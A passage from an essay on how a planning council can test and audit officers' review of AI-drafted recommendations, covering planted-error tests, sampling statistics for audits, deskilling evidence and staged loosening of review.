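A web team can compare complaints and sales within weeks of launch. A council could revisit a sample of extensions a year after completion and ask the neighbours about light and noise, but it can't check the extensions it refused in this way. The council could test whether the tool itself helps by copying the bail experiment and hiding the recommendation in a random half of cases. It would need to repeat the test, because people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits.

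### Planting wrong recommendations

Airport security has a more direct test. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screener whether she found them. A council could do something similar with planning drafts:

1. Take closed cases on which several experienced planners agree about the right decision.
2. Make some of the recommendations wrong by deleting the protected oak, misquoting a depth limit or leaving out a neighbour's letter.
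3. Mix these with unaltered cases, so that an officer who objects to everything doesn't get a perfect score.
4. Ask officers to review them at their normal pace, on their normal screen.
5. Count the errors they catch and the good recommendations they reject.

Closed cases are the safest choice for tests with planted errors. If the council uses live applications, the system has to block any decision based on a planted error, even if the officer approves it, and the test mustn't delay the real application. Officers should know that tests happen but not when they will happen.

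Suppose the officers catch 26 of 40 planted errors, or 65%, with a 95% interval of about 50–78%. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, roughly 3.5% of all decisions would be wrong because an officer missed the error, with a range of 2.2% to 5%. The test is much less precise for individuals. An officer who catches 5 of 8 could have a true rate between about 31% and 86%, so it would be unfair to discipline her over the result.

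How many planted errors reviewers catch depends heavily on the kind of error. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose which legal provision applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Their odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher when the AI's wrong suggestion was out of scope than when it was a near miss. If people corrected 30% of near misses, for example, they would correct about 81% of out-of-scope errors. A council that plants only absurd errors will therefore overestimate how well its officers catch mistakes. It should also plant plausible ones, such as a four-metre limit where the policy allows three. Even then, the result may overstate how many real errors officers find, because real errors include kinds that nobody thought to plant.

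More training won't always help officers who do badly. The EDPS sets out four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024): reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to use their power and the intention to prevent harm. If an officer noticed the missing oak but was afraid of falling short of her daily target, the target should be changed.

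### Auditing finished decisions

Besides planting errors to test its reviewers, an office can audit its finished decisions. A second planner takes a random sample, including cases where the officer agreed with the software, and decides each one without seeing the software's recommendation or the first decision.

If she finds no errors in 300 cases, the true error rate could still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

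1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A quick approximation is three divided by the number of clean cases. To show that errors are below one in a thousand, the council would need about 3,000 clean cases, which few councils could afford to audit.

The 1% is an average over all cases. If only six of the 300 involved listed buildings, the error rate for listed buildings could be as high as 39%. The auditor also misses errors, and if she finds only 65% of them, the upper limit on the overall error rate rises to about 1.5%. The EDPS notes that sampling finds harm after it has happened, and suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

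Some offices send reviewers only the cases that the software marks as uncertain. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. These reviewers would never see a mistake the software was confident about, so the audit has to include cases the software didn't flag.

### Losing the skill to check

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Engineers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to step in when the system fails but may be out of practice by then. Bainbridge also wrote, in a line the EDPS quotes, that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task," because the employer installed the system to do the job better than the operator does.

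Planning officers could face a milder version of this problem. Their successors may not learn which policies conflict and what drawings tend to leave out if they only edit drafts, because experienced officers learned this by writing many reports.

There is little direct evidence that professionals lose skill from using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found it in only one study, of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% of the 648 they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The 95% interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

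*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to the study, which wasn't randomised. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, the researchers didn't report how long each examination took, and other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, didn't fall significantly. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when working without the AI, which would still be bad for patients but easier to reverse than a lost skill.

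There is even less evidence from design. In *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 120 articles by interface designers and other practitioners, along with 62 Reddit posts and 1,575 comments. Many writers were optimistic about handing repetitive work to AI, but some worried about relying on it too much and losing critical skills. The study analysed opinions and didn't measure anyone's skill. No study described here measures skill loss among architects or planners, so the case for precautions rests on Bainbridge's reasoning and on evidence from other professions.

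The obvious precaution is for staff to work regularly without the software. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, calls restoring the lost practice the most straightforward remedy in principle. An office could randomly choose one in ten of each officer's cases to be handled without the software. If the tool saves 35% of the time on a case, this lowers the overall saving to 31.5%. The office can also compare aided and unaided decisions over time, and will notice if the unaided ones get worse. Nobody has shown that one in ten is the right share. New staff probably need far more unaided cases, since they still have to acquire the skill.

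Not every skill is worth this effort. An architect needs to read a plan well enough to see that the model has left out the tower next door, but she doesn't need to count sun rays by hand.

### Loosening and tightening review

If the tests go well, continuing to check everything as closely as at the start wastes time that officers could spend on harder cases. The office can loosen review in stages, as long as it decides beforehand what would make it tighten review again. Utah's 2026 pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions loosens review in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

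A council might use the stages below. The numbers are examples, and the council should set its own based on how much harm an error would cause.

| Stage | Review | Loosen when | Tighten or stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cases | Officers test the tool, and no decision takes effect | The tool meets its error limit and officers catch at least 80 of 100 planted errors | Either result falls short |
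| Full review | An officer checks every line, and a second planner audits one case in five | 300 audits in a row find no errors | An audit finds a serious error, or officers catch under 65% of planted errors |
| Lighter review | An officer decides every case but uses a shorter checklist for routine ones, and a second planner audits 100 random cases a quarter | No further loosening | An audit finds a serious error or four errors of any kind, or officers catch under 65% of planted errors |

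If the true error rate is 1%, a threshold of four errors in 100 cases will rarely lead the council to tighten review unnecessarily, because chance will produce four or more errors in only about 2% of quarters. If the rate has risen to 5%, a single quarter's audit will find at least four errors about 74% of the time, and at least one of two quarterly audits will do so about 93% of the time. A council that wants to react faster can audit more cases, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

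In the table, an officer is involved in every case because data protection law makes it risky to have her check only a sample. A design office choosing button colours could check only a sample, since a bad choice is easy to reverse.

The council should retest the tool on closed cases immediately after events such as a new version of the model or a change in planning policy. It should stop using the tool for a type of application if an error could injure someone, or if the tool keeps misreading the same policy after the vendor has tried to fix it.

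Somebody needs the power to check that human review works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a recruitment example in which reviewers can ignore the software's evaluation of an applicant, while a separate group that monitors the whole system can warn the reviewers or switch the evaluation off. In a council, that group shouldn't answer to the manager whose targets depend on faster decisions. The EDPS also describes a proposal to publish the results of tests on human oversight and to rotate auditors so that they don't grow too close to the people they audit.

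A council must also be able to stop using the software in practice. If it has let its experienced officers go, switching the software off may create a backlog of months, and the council will be tempted to explain away bad audit results. Before relaxing human review, a council should have its team work without the software for a week and count how many applications they can decide.
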